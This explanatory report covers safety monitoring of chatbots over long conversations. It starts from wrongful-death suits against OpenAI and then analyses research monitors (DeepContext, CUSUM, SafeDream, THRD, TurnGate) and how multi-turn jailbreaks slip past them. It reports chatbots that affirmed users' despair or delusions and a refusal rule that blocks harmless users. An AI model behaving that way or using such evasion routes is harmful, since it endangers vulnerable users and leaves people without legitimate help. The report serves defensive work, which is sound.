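As a measure of how much safeguards can weaken, the complaint cites two sets of results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from the GPT-5 safety report. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in tests with several turns. The Raines argue that OpenAI had relied on the easier, single-prompt kind of test before releasing GPT-4o. The requests in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, in which case the number of turns explains only part of the gap.

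OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's answer, filed that November. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

No trial has settled these questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists both the Raine and the Brooks cases. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, explains in its *Case Update* that a single court in San Francisco will handle the preliminary stages. The proceeding was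 still open in mid-October 2026, apparently without a trial date. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe four new private lawsuits that Tech Justice Law expects to join the proceeding, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general.

### Missed signals and unused flags

If the allegations are right, OpenAI's monitoring failed Adam Raine in two ways that need different repairs. The classifier missed the danger in his last photograph, which it scored at 0%. It did flag 377 messages, but neither a person nor an automated system put the flags together or acted on the pattern.

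A more sensitive threshold can't fix the first failure. In August 2025 OpenAI said that harmful content usually got past its blocks because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds. This helps with content that scores slightly too low, but a threshold low enough to catch an image that scores zero would also catch every holiday photograph. To catch only the harmful image, the classifier would need to interpret it using the earlier conversation, as a full-history classifier or one with a conversation state could.

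The second failure could be fixed without a better classifier. If the family's figures are correct, a weekly count of each user's high-confidence flags would have risen long before April. According to the Raines, ChatGPT kept a memory of Adam that included his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". But the memory's purpose was to personalise replies. The Raines allege that OpenAI's written rules required the model to assume good intentions, and that it therefore treated each new request as innocent, whatever Adam had told it before.

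A company also has to decide what to do once flags accumulate. In August 2025 OpenAI sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could ban an account or refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That choice is defensible, but it left most of the response to the model's replies, which OpenAI had just described as less reliable in long conversations.

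OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help is consistent with the claim that nobody acted on the pattern, because a system that reacts to each message separately can recommend a crisis line a hundred times without ever doing anything more. A record of the earlier referrals would at least show that they weren't working. At the time, OpenAI was considering ways for ChatGPT to contact someone the user trusts. That might have been a useful next step, though nobody can know whether it would have saved him.

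A smaller share of alarms is false here than in most misuse monitoring, because suicidal intent is less rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the users who express it in a given week and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Per million users, it raises about 1,200 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in nine is real. Human reviewers couldn't read the conversations of the roughly 9 million people it would flag each week. But a more careful reply takes far less work than a review, and many of the people who received a careful reply by mistake might not mind.

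### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes two changes designed to connect these signals. The company trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs from earlier in the same conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another. A safety summary is a conversation state kept after the conversation ends, and using it is a form of cross-conversation monitoring.

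A separate model, trained for reasoning about safety, writes the summaries. It is meant to write them only in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might matter and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI has not published exactly what triggers a summary, and says only that it lasts for "a limited time".

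The summary affects a reply only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or guide the user towards safer alternatives and support. Otherwise it is supposed to answer normally. OpenAI says these summaries are not a general memory of the user, so they are almost the opposite of the memory that the Raines describe.

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Tuesday that they have lost their job and can't see a reason to go on. On Thursday they open a new chat and ask for help writing a note about who should look after their dog. By itself, the request seems to be about pet care. If ChatGPT has a summary of Tuesday's conversation, it can recognise that the note might be a farewell and ask how the person is doing before it helps.

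In an article about delusional conversations, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that researchers there want developers to consider filters that flag such conversations, but accept that privacy could be an obstacle. Privacy also affects how long ChatGPT should keep a summary. Notes about someone's mental health are highly private, which is a good reason to delete them quickly. But if the notes lasted only a week, ChatGPT would lose track of a person who mentioned suicide once a month.

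Safety summaries might not have helped Brooks, no matter how long they lasted. OpenAI limits them to self-harm and harm to others for now, and a man who believes he is saving the world may show no sign of either.

### How large were the gains?

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The company reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm and by 16% where it was harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

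OpenAI doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points, and it doesn't give the starting rates needed to work it out. If ChatGPT had previously responded safely in 40% of the tests, for example, a relative gain of 50% would raise that to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%. "Improved by 50%" normally means a relative gain, but companies often use the phrase loosely.

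The figures still set an upper limit on how often ChatGPT responded safely before the changes, because no model can respond safely more than 100% of the time.

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier rate, if percentage points | Highest possible earlier rate, if relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 84% | 86% |
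| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 61% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 48% | 66% |

On either reading, the earlier version failed at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The tests were deliberately hard, so this isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Yet in October 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. Either the new tests were much harder or later models had become worse, and harder tests seem more likely. A reliability figure for long conversations therefore depends heavily on who wrote the conversations and how.

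The October announcement was clearer about its other results. The share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%, a gain of 14 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms. Because OpenAI published both rates, readers can also calculate that failures fell by about three-fifths, which they cannot do for the May figures.

The gains in single conversations also provide little evidence about the summaries, which carry information between conversations. Only the 39% and 52% figures are directly relevant to the summaries, and even those reflect two changes, because OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the added context more carefully.

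### When a summary is wrong

OpenAI also had the summaries graded. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

OpenAI doesn't publish the distribution of scores behind the 4.34 average, so the average could reflect a minor problem or a serious one. If every summary scored 4 or 5, about two-thirds contained some small flaw. If every summary scored 1 or 5, about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect.

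An error in a summary matters more than an error in a single reply because it persists. A dialogue state tracker that keeps only its own record can't recover from a mistake until the user brings the subject up again, and someone who has opened a new chat about something else has no reason to.

The summary might make someone seem more dangerous than they are. If the person in the earlier example had been describing a character in their novel on Tuesday, and the note attributed the character's despair to them, ChatGPT could treat an ordinary question about a dog as a possible farewell. Some people would just find that odd, but others, including some who need to talk about painful subjects, might learn not to discuss them with ChatGPT. When the concern is harm to others, a false note might lead ChatGPT to treat a crime novelist or a frightened victim as a threat.

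The opposite error is harder to notice and probably worse. If Tuesday's note recorded only that the user was stressed about losing a job, Thursday's request would look harmless again. ChatGPT might even be less careful than it would have been without a note, since it would look as if somebody had already checked. Any compact conversation state loses details, but here the lost detail could be the one that mattered most.

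OpenAI checked whether the summaries harmed ordinary conversations. It found that replies in everyday chats stayed broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries. These results are reassuring about the typical user, but they don't measure what share of harmless users or conversations receive a summary they shouldn't have. A few thousand people with badly wrong summaries would have almost no effect on an average over everyday chats.

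### Escalation without toxic language

Safety summaries record what a user has disclosed, but in Brooks's conversations many of the warning signs were in the assistant's replies, which were friendly and would have passed a filter for abusive language. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) tried to detect this kind of harm, in which a chatbot gradually deepens someone's distress by affirming it. One of their examples is Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a romantic role. As they describe it, the chatbot answered his despair with affection and stayed in character.

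Their method, GAUGE, uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token before choosing one. GAUGE looks up the probabilities of a list of emotional words, including words for sadness and anger, whether or not the model goes on to use them. A reply can therefore look risky even if its wording is mild.

For each reply, GAUGE takes the logarithms of these probabilities and averages them over all the tokens. The result is a list of numbers, *z*, with one number for each emotional word. To learn which words indicate harm, Park and colleagues used dialogues that people had already labelled safe or harmful. They began with a list of weights, λ, all set to zero, and updated it after each example:

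λ ← (1 − β)λ + α*S**ẑ*.

Here *ẑ* is *z* rescaled to length 1, and *S* is 1 for a harmful dialogue and −1 for a safe one. The number α controls how far each example moves the weights, and β controls how quickly the influence of older examples fades. The weights move towards the pattern of emotional words in harmful dialogues and away from the pattern in safe ones.

Once the weights are fixed, GAUGE gives each new reply two risk scores. The first is the cosine of the angle between λ and *z*, which is high when the reply's pattern resembles that of the harmful examples. The second measures how strongly the reply concentrates on the risky words, compared with what is usual for those words. GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway.

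Park and colleagues tested GAUGE with Llama 3.1, a small open model, on dialogues about emotional and mental health risks from a dataset called DiaSafety. They measured the chance that a harmful dialogue scores higher than a safe one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. GAUGE's best version reached 0.67 and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.59. Two classifiers for hateful and toxic language got 0.51 and 0.34. The second did worse than guessing, perhaps because the harmful replies in this data are often the more pleasant ones. Instructing Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful conversations gave 0.50.

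So GAUGE is better than filters built for other purposes, but 0.67 is a weak result for a monitor. Its F1 score was 0.64. Judging by the scores of the methods that did no better than guessing, about 46% of the test dialogues appear to have been harmful, so flagging every dialogue would give an F1 of about 0.63.

The larger problem is that the test contains no escalation. DiaSafety consists of single-turn dialogues, each with one message and one reply, so the results show only that GAUGE can sometimes detect a harmful reply. Nobody has tested whether its scores would rise steadily over a conversation like Brooks's and stay low in a harmless one of the same length.

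Park and colleagues also warn that GAUGE may score sympathy as harm. A counsellor might reasonably say "I understand why you feel hopeless", but that sentence is full of the emotional signals that raise the score. If a company used such a score to block replies, ChatGPT's replies might become colder towards the people who most need kindness. The word list is also fixed, so it may miss the slang and emojis that teenagers use.

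Another approach is to give a capable model the whole conversation and ask it directly for a judgment. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) presents a classifier that does this to look for signs that a user is forming a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.1 evaluates each user message and each reply together with everything that came before, so it has the context that a single-turn test leaves out. It repeats every judgment several times. This method requires far more computation than GAUGE, especially in conversations as long as Brooks's.

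## Scores that add up risk over a conversation

When a monitor gives a capable model the whole conversation at every turn, the model has more to process each time. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by carrying a score or a compact record from one turn to the next. Most of their monitors are designed to detect harmful requests spread over a conversation, not off-purpose ones, so they are tested mainly on simulated attacks.

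### The cost of re-reading a transcript

Language models normally compare each token in a text with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* gives the example of 24 turns with 256 tokens each. Each layer of the model makes about 38 million comparisons to read all 6,144 tokens together, but only about 1.6 million to read the turns separately.

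But a live monitor has to decide at every turn. If it rereads the conversation from the beginning each time, it makes about 321 million comparisons per layer over the whole conversation, roughly 200 times as many as a per-turn classifier. That ratio overstates the difference in total computation, because the rest of a model's work grows only in proportion to length. Caching the results for earlier text brings the number of comparisons back down to 38 million or fewer, but the operator must then store those results for every open conversation. A company that runs its own assistant can instead reuse what the assistant's model has already computed.

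### How DeepContext updates its record

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, present a monitor that processes each message only once. A small language model first converts the latest user message into a list of numbers, *e*ₜ, giving more weight to words that matter for safety. As in CRAFT, the forecaster of hostile comments, a recurrent network then uses this list to update a record of the conversation, *h*, which has 2,048 numbers however long the conversation becomes:

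*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ*c*ₜ.

Here *c*ₜ is a proposed new record, which the network calculates from the new message and the old record. The weight *z*ₜ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old record to replace.

One of the booking trackers described earlier mixes old and new beliefs in the same way, but with a single weight, λ. DeepContext calculates a separate weight for every number in the record at every turn. Suppose one number is 0.8 and the proposed value is 0.1. It falls only to 0.765 with a weight of 0.05, but to 0.17 with a weight of 0.9. The network can therefore keep an early detail through many unrelated messages, or discard it at once.

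A classifier then estimates the risk from both *h*ₜ and *e*ₜ. Including *e*ₜ directly lets one openly harmful message raise an alarm even after a long harmless conversation.

The encoder takes only the user's messages, so the record doesn't appear to show how much the assistant revealed in its replies, which is a serious gap.

### What DeepContext caught

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 examples, about a fifth of them malicious. The public datasets they list make up about 39% of the examples, and the full collection is proprietary.

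They tested it on 210 attack conversations and 800 harmless ones. The table compares it with some of the other monitors. The paper doesn't give false positive rates, so the third column is calculated from the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Attack conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 19 ms |
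| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 3.4% | 317 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 5.9% | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 1.8% | 64 ms |

DeepContext's F1 was 0.84, and the next best was 0.67. GPT-5 nano flagged almost the same share of harmless conversations as DeepContext but caught far fewer attacks. The response times are less certain because GPT-5 nano's time includes network delay, and the paper gives Granite Guardian's as 125 milliseconds in its results but 1,430 in its discussion.

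It isn't clear how much of DeepContext's advantage comes from the record, because Albrethsen and colleagues didn't test a version without one. On a separate benchmark of single prompts, with no earlier conversation to remember, DeepContext had an F1 of 0.98 and the next best monitor had 0.88. So its encoder or its training data must account for some of the lead. A third of the attack conversations also came from collections that had supplied training data, though the individual examples were different.

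Length is another possible explanation. The attack conversations had a median of 7 turns and the harmless ones 4, so a network that counted turns would have had an advantage. In an extreme case, Mishra and colleagues found that the number of turns alone perfectly separates the two classes in the CoSafe dataset. DeepContext's longest harmless test conversation had 18 turns, so the test can't show how often DeepContext would flag a harmless conversation of 50 turns.

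The test gives some evidence against feeding a guard model the whole transcript. When Albrethsen and colleagues gave four of the other models either the full conversation or its last five turns, none did better with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns. These are small models, and a stronger one might make better use of the early turns.

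If 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack, as in the earlier examples, only about 1 in 400 of DeepContext's alarms would be for a real attack. Some of the false positives in the test came from conversations about calling software functions, where DeepContext apparently misclassified complicated technical instructions as an attempt to inject code.

### CUSUM

A much simpler running score needs only a per-turn classifier and some arithmetic. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a change in a series of measurements. If *x*ₜ is the risk score of turn *t*, the running total is

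*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

starting from zero. The constant *k* is the score the operator is willing to treat as normal. Only the excess over *k* adds to the total, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold *h* (a single number here, unlike DeepContext's record).

Suppose *k* is 0.25 and *h* is 0.6, and a conversation slowly becomes riskier.

| Turn | Score | Added to the total | Running total |
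|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The alarm comes at turn 5, although a per-turn classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged nothing. The running total can also miss a message that the per-turn classifier would catch. A single message that scores 0.8 adds only 0.55 to a total of zero, so an operator should keep the per-turn threshold as well.

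The zero in the formula stops a harmless opening from offsetting later risk. Without it, 20 turns at 0.05 would take the total down to −4, and a conversation that then moved to 0.45 would need 24 more turns to raise an alarm instead of four.

CUSUM is closely related to the belief updates used in dialogue systems. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts each risk score to the logarithm of its odds and sets *k* to the average for harmless conversations. It cites a 1986 proof that CUSUM detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. That proof assumes independent measurements and known distributions before and after the change, and conversations meet neither condition.

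In its main test, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attack conversations and flagged 7.9% of harmless ones. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% and flagged 13.8%. CUSUM also made warnings later, on average 1.11 turns before the assistant complied instead of 1.49. Any stricter rule for flagging would have some of these effects, but cutting false alarms by more than two-fifths while losing about five percentage points of detection looks like a good trade.

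SafeDream can raise an alarm before the total reaches the threshold. When the total is close, a small network simulates eight harmful and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long, and SafeDream raises the alarm if the two groups end up far enough apart. The harmless continuations matter a great deal, because without them SafeDream flagged 25.6% of harmless conversations. Kim and colleagues used simulated replies for the opposite purpose, to hold back alarms about quarrels that might calm down.

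Adding up turn scores can't reveal risk that the scores don't reflect. In the billing conversation, only the sixth request scores above 0.25, so the total rises to 0.13 and then falls back to zero. With *k* at 0.05 and *h* at 0.5, CUSUM would raise an alarm at the sixth request, but it would also raise one at the eleventh turn of any harmless conversation that stayed at 0.10.

Corll found the same limit with a different formula, which adds the highest turn score to a bonus for the share of turns that look suspicious. The formula caught most attacks that used recognisable phrases, but it caught no attacks in two other collections, where the wording was innocuous. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a CUSUM monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of conversations that ended in a successful attack, and in 15.1% of those that did not.

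### Long work near a sensitive subject

Suppose a nurse spends an afternoon asking an assistant about maximum doses and drug interactions, and every message scores 0.30. The conversation never gets worse, but each turn adds 0.05 to the total, and CUSUM raises an alarm at turn 13. With the same settings, when the alarm goes off depends only on how far the usual score is above *k*.

| Score at every turn | First alarm |
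|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never |
| 0.26 | Turn 61 |
| 0.30 | Turn 13 |
| 0.35 | Turn 7 |
| 0.45 | Turn 4 |

CUSUM treats a long conversation with a steady, slightly raised risk score the same as a short one that is getting worse. This is reasonable in a factory, where a machine that is always slightly off needs repair. In a conversation, a steady, slightly raised score may only mean that the user works in medicine, security or law.

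Raising *k* to 0.35 would avoid flagging the nurse's conversation. But if the score in the first example stayed at 0.45, the change would also delay that alarm from turn 5 to turn 9. By then the user might have the whole answer.

The monitor could instead set a baseline for each conversation from its first few turns. That would suit the nurse, whose questions are about drugs from the start, but it would work badly for a conversation that drifts immediately, because the baseline would include the drift.

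The operator could probably do better by having each alarm trigger one reading of the full transcript by a stronger model, and resetting the total to zero if that model finds nothing wrong. In a 50-turn conversation, the nurse would trigger three of these checks without noticing. If the alarm ended the conversation instead, the same settings would cut the nurse off at turn 13. Reading the transcript three times also takes far less compute than reading it 50 times.

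Real scores also fluctuate, so even a conversation with an average score below *k* can trigger a false alarm if it lasts long enough. The simple belief about tax advice had a limit on false alarms, however long the conversation. CUSUM has no such limit, because each return to zero starts a new run that could cross *h* by chance. Setting *h* therefore requires scores from long harmless conversations, which are scarce in these studies. Conversations in SafeDream's main dataset, for example, average about five turns.

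### Rules tuned on one model

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) tested whether monitors, including CUSUM, could detect a fall in the accuracy of a model's answers. CUSUM did poorly, but the subject of the conversations never changed, so the result doesn't show that CUSUM is poor at detecting topic drift.

Each dialogue had 100 turns about one task, such as tracking stock in several warehouses. Every turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. In some dialogues the questions became harder at set points, and the monitor was supposed to detect the resulting drop in accuracy.

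Şenol developed cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama 3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The monitor could compare answers with the correct ones, which a live monitor wouldn't have. But it averaged accuracy over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, even though some changes came at turn 34.

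In a later check, Şenol removed that delay by comparing each answer with the first 30 turns. With Llama 3, this version detected 14 of the 18 changes but also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues where the difficulty stayed the same. With GPT-4o-mini, the model Şenol had used to set the threshold, it raised no false alarms in 12 such dialogues.

These results suggest that an operator who changes the assistant or the classifier should choose *k* and *h* again, though they don't measure how well CUSUM detects topic drift. Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem with the threshold for their stateful model, which they had chosen on synthetic conversations. The model ranked human-written attacks above harmless chats fairly well, but it caught only 20.7% of the attacks at that threshold.

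Another version of that model was even more sensitive to the choice of threshold. At 0.476 it flagged all the harmless conversations in a sample of real chats, and at 0.492 it flagged none. The paper also reports that it caught 90% of the synthetic attacks at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising the threshold can't catch more attacks if the model and test set stay the same, so the 100% figure is hard to trust.

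Şenol also calculated that a monitor can reliably detect only large drops in accuracy from a single conversation. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, a monitor could average its accuracy over 20 answers, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Accuracy would then have to fall by 24 percentage points, to 56%, for the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Pooling 18 dialogues at the same turn reduces the required drop to 5 points.

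Risk scores contain more information than right-or-wrong answers, so a topic monitor that uses them may need fewer turns to detect drift. But many chats end before the twentieth turn. Pooling scores across conversations helps an operator discover that an assistant is getting worse for everyone, though it can't detect drift in one customer's conversation.

The study also supports keeping a record outside the transcript. When the models worked from the full history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even though the questions didn't get harder. When they received an exact summary of the current state instead, their accuracy after turn 20 was 65% to 71%. The summaries came from a program that always had the right answer, so summaries written by a model would presumably help less.

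### THRD and permanent refusal

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine a score for the latest message with judgments about the past. One language-model check gives the message a risk score *R* from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation history and labels it safe or unsafe, and a third judges whether a reply might help someone do harm. The combined score is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × √(α*H*² + β*A*²),

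where *H* and *A* come from the previous turn's judgments of the history and the reply. Each is zero if the judgment was favourable and a fixed positive number otherwise, and α and β are weights. The past counts in full when the latest message looks harmless (*R* = 1) and not at all when the message is bad enough by itself (*R* = 5).

THRD then adds a penalty if *F* has risen over three consecutive turns. As Ma and colleagues write the condition, a score that stays the same also qualifies, so the nurse could be penalized even if the score doesn't rise. The assistant refuses if the score is above 3.5 and answers with extra safety instructions if it is between 2.0 and 3.5.

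Automated multi-turn attacks against two small models succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with THRD. This is the largest improvement of any design here, but THRD takes about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with the other on a single consumer graphics card, mostly to re-read the history. Removing the history check raised the success rate in one test from 1.6% to 26.1%, so THRD relies on a full-history classifier despite its running score.

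Once THRD refuses a message, it refuses every later message in the conversation without checking it. The reported over-refusal rates, 12.4% and 18.8%, come from single prompts, so they don't include the effect of this rule. The prompts are harmless but were chosen to look dangerous, and the undefended models refused 9.6% and 16.0% of them. Ordinary users would therefore face fewer refusals. But even if THRD wrongly refused only 1% of ordinary messages, and its errors were independent, it would shut down about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations.

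When Ma and colleagues turned off the permanent refusal, the attack success rate in the same test rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. They say the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose systems. It would be absurd for the billing assistant, since one question about tax would stop the customer from getting help with a late fee.

### Comparing turn summaries

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (June 2026) encodes each turn separately as a summary of 768 numbers, instead of compressing the conversation into one score or record. A second network compares the summaries with each other and can look up individual words in any turn.

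This takes far less computation than reading everything together, which needs about 38 million comparisons per layer. Comparing 24 summaries and one extra entry for the whole conversation takes 625, and letting each of them look up any of the 6,144 tokens takes about 154,000. The drawback is that the detector has to keep every turn up to a limit of 24, after which it keeps only the latest 24.

On 14,038 test conversations, the detector had an F1 of 0.939, caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model in the comparison, had an F1 of 0.869, caught 78.3% of attacks and flagged 5.8% of harmless conversations. The developers had trained the detector on 98,626 labelled conversations, including many of the same kinds of attack, whereas Claude is a general model. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

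The training data also included hard negatives, such as harmless conversations that gradually become more complex. These probably help with cases like the nurse's, though the results don't include a separate error rate for them.

The developers also tested simpler versions. When they replaced the second network with an average of the turn summaries, detection fell to 75.6% and false positives rose to 4.6%. A version that couldn't look up individual words caught 90.8% of attacks, almost as many as the full detector, but flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations. The summaries therefore seem to be enough to recognise a suspicious pattern, while the exact words help the detector avoid false positives.

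The 2.8% applies when the detector classifies each conversation once, near its end. A live monitor would have to run it after every turn, which creates more chances for a false alarm and leaves less evidence for each decision.

### Does distance from the opening subject indicate risk?

It seems natural to measure drift by how far a conversation has moved from where it started. Mishra and colleagues include this measure in a framework that combines three signals:

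- The distance from the opening intent is 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ), where *e*₀ and *e*ₜ are lists of numbers representing the user's initial aim and the conversation now.
- The information gathered is the share of sensitive facts about each person or organisation that the assistant has disclosed. The framework squares this share, so half a profile counts as a quarter and a complete one counts in full.
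- Growing compliance is the rate at which the assistant's refusals have become rarer, normally over the last six turns.

The framework rescales the first and last signals, then adds all three with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Mishra and colleagues tested this sum on 240 synthetic conversations, and it performed badly. The chance that a harmful conversation scored higher than a harmless one was 0.598, not much better than guessing. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, the sum flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

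Distance alone scored 0.553, but this average conceals very different results for three kinds of harmful conversation.

| Kind of harmful conversation | Distance alone | All three signals |
|---|---|---|
| A barred request split into parts | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| An assistant gradually persuaded to comply | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facts about a person gathered piece by piece | 0.000 | 0.159 |

A score of 0.000 means that every harmless conversation of that kind moved further from its opening than every harmful one. This makes sense because someone compiling a profile of one person has no reason to change the subject. The perfect scores partly reflect the templates that generated the conversations. On conversations with human-written user messages, distance from the opening scored 0.616.

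When Mishra and colleagues searched for the best weights on a larger set with five kinds of harm, distance got a weight of zero and growing compliance got 0.95. The sum still scored only 0.784 with those weights. The compliance signal comes from a list of refusal phrases, and its labels agreed with Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5% of 200 turns, so its high weight may not carry over to real conversations.

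A small recurrent network that used the same signals, plus a few others such as reply length, did much better at first, scoring 0.993. But its score fell to 0.829 on a version of the benchmark with reworded messages. A network trained without any examples of piecemeal fact-gathering scored 0.000 on such examples. Learning to combine the signals evidently didn't enable the network to recognize harm in general.

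Yan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that distance from the opening message isn't essential. For each attack conversation, they had GPT-4o write a harmless one of similar length on the topic of the first message. SafeDream still scored 0.908 at telling the two kinds apart. It could not have relied on the starting topic, though some of the harmful conversations may have moved further from the opening than their harmless counterparts.

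Distance therefore seems to be a poor general measure of risk. It makes more sense for an assistant with a single purpose, where leaving the subject is itself against the rules. Mishra and colleagues suggest giving distance more weight in educational assistants that must follow a syllabus. Even there, an operator would do better to measure distance from the permitted subjects than from the student's first message, which may already be off topic.

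## TurnGate and the turn at which help becomes harmful

TurnGate, a monitor that Shen and colleagues released in May 2026, checks whether each reply, combined with everything the assistant has already revealed, would complete what someone needs to carry out a harmful aim. If so, it blocks the reply before it reaches the user. TurnGate doesn't measure topic drift, because a conversation can become dangerous without moving far from its opening subject.

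### Defining the closure turn

Shen and colleagues number the exchanges in a conversation. At exchange *t*, the monitor has the earlier exchanges, the new user message and the candidate response, which together make up *x*ₜ. If *g* is the user's aim, then Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) is 1 when the information in *x*ₜ is enough for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 when it isn't. The closure turn is the first exchange at which this happens:

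*t*\* = min{*t* : Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1}.

A harmless conversation has no closure turn, and neither does a harmful one in which the assistant never reveals enough, so *t*\* is infinite in both cases.

In the billing conversation, suppose the barred aim is to work out this year's tax deduction. By the sixth exchange, the customer has the itemised invoice and the business share of the usage. The sixth reply adds the rule for combining them, which makes it the closure turn. The seventh reply only does the arithmetic and gives the figure of $432.

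But a customer who already knew the rule would have had enough information after the fifth exchange. The closure turn depends partly on what the user knows, which a transcript doesn't fully reveal, so Shen and colleagues treat their closure labels as estimates.

### A stopping problem

At each exchange the monitor either passes the reply, and the conversation continues, or blocks it, which in this setup ends the conversation. Mathematicians call this a stopping problem. It differs from ordinary classification because the monitor can usually pass a reply and still block a later one. If the closure turn is the fifth exchange, passing the third reply does no damage and gives the monitor two more exchanges of evidence, but passing the fifth can't be undone.

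Shen and colleagues give each outcome a value. Here η is the exchange at which the monitor blocks.

| Conversation | What the monitor does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never blocks | +*u*(ben) |
| Harmless | Blocks at any point | −*c*(fp) |
| Harmful | Blocks at the closure turn (η = *t*\*) | +*u*(hit) |
| Harmful | Blocks early (η < *t*\*) | −*c*(early) × (1 − φ) |
| Harmful | Blocks too late or never (η > *t*\*) | −*c*(miss) |

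The number φ can give partial credit for an early block that comes close to the closure turn. In an example from *TurnGate*, a summary page for the project (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the block comes at the second exchange and the closure turn is the fourth. The strictest version of φ gives this block no credit, a linear version gives 2/4, or 0.5, and a squared version gives 0.25.

How sure the monitor should be before it blocks depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, and ignore the other values. The monitor should then block once the chance that this reply completes a harmful aim passes 1%. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, evidence from the transcript has to raise the odds at least a hundredfold to reach that threshold.

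Shen and colleagues penalise a monitor for stopping a harmful user too soon because the early part of a harmful conversation often looks just like a harmless one, so a monitor that blocks there will also interrupt people with innocent aims. But the formula already penalises those interruptions separately, through *c*(fp). An operator could reasonably set the penalty for early blocks close to zero and count any block before the closure turn as a success.

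### Why the monitor reads the reply

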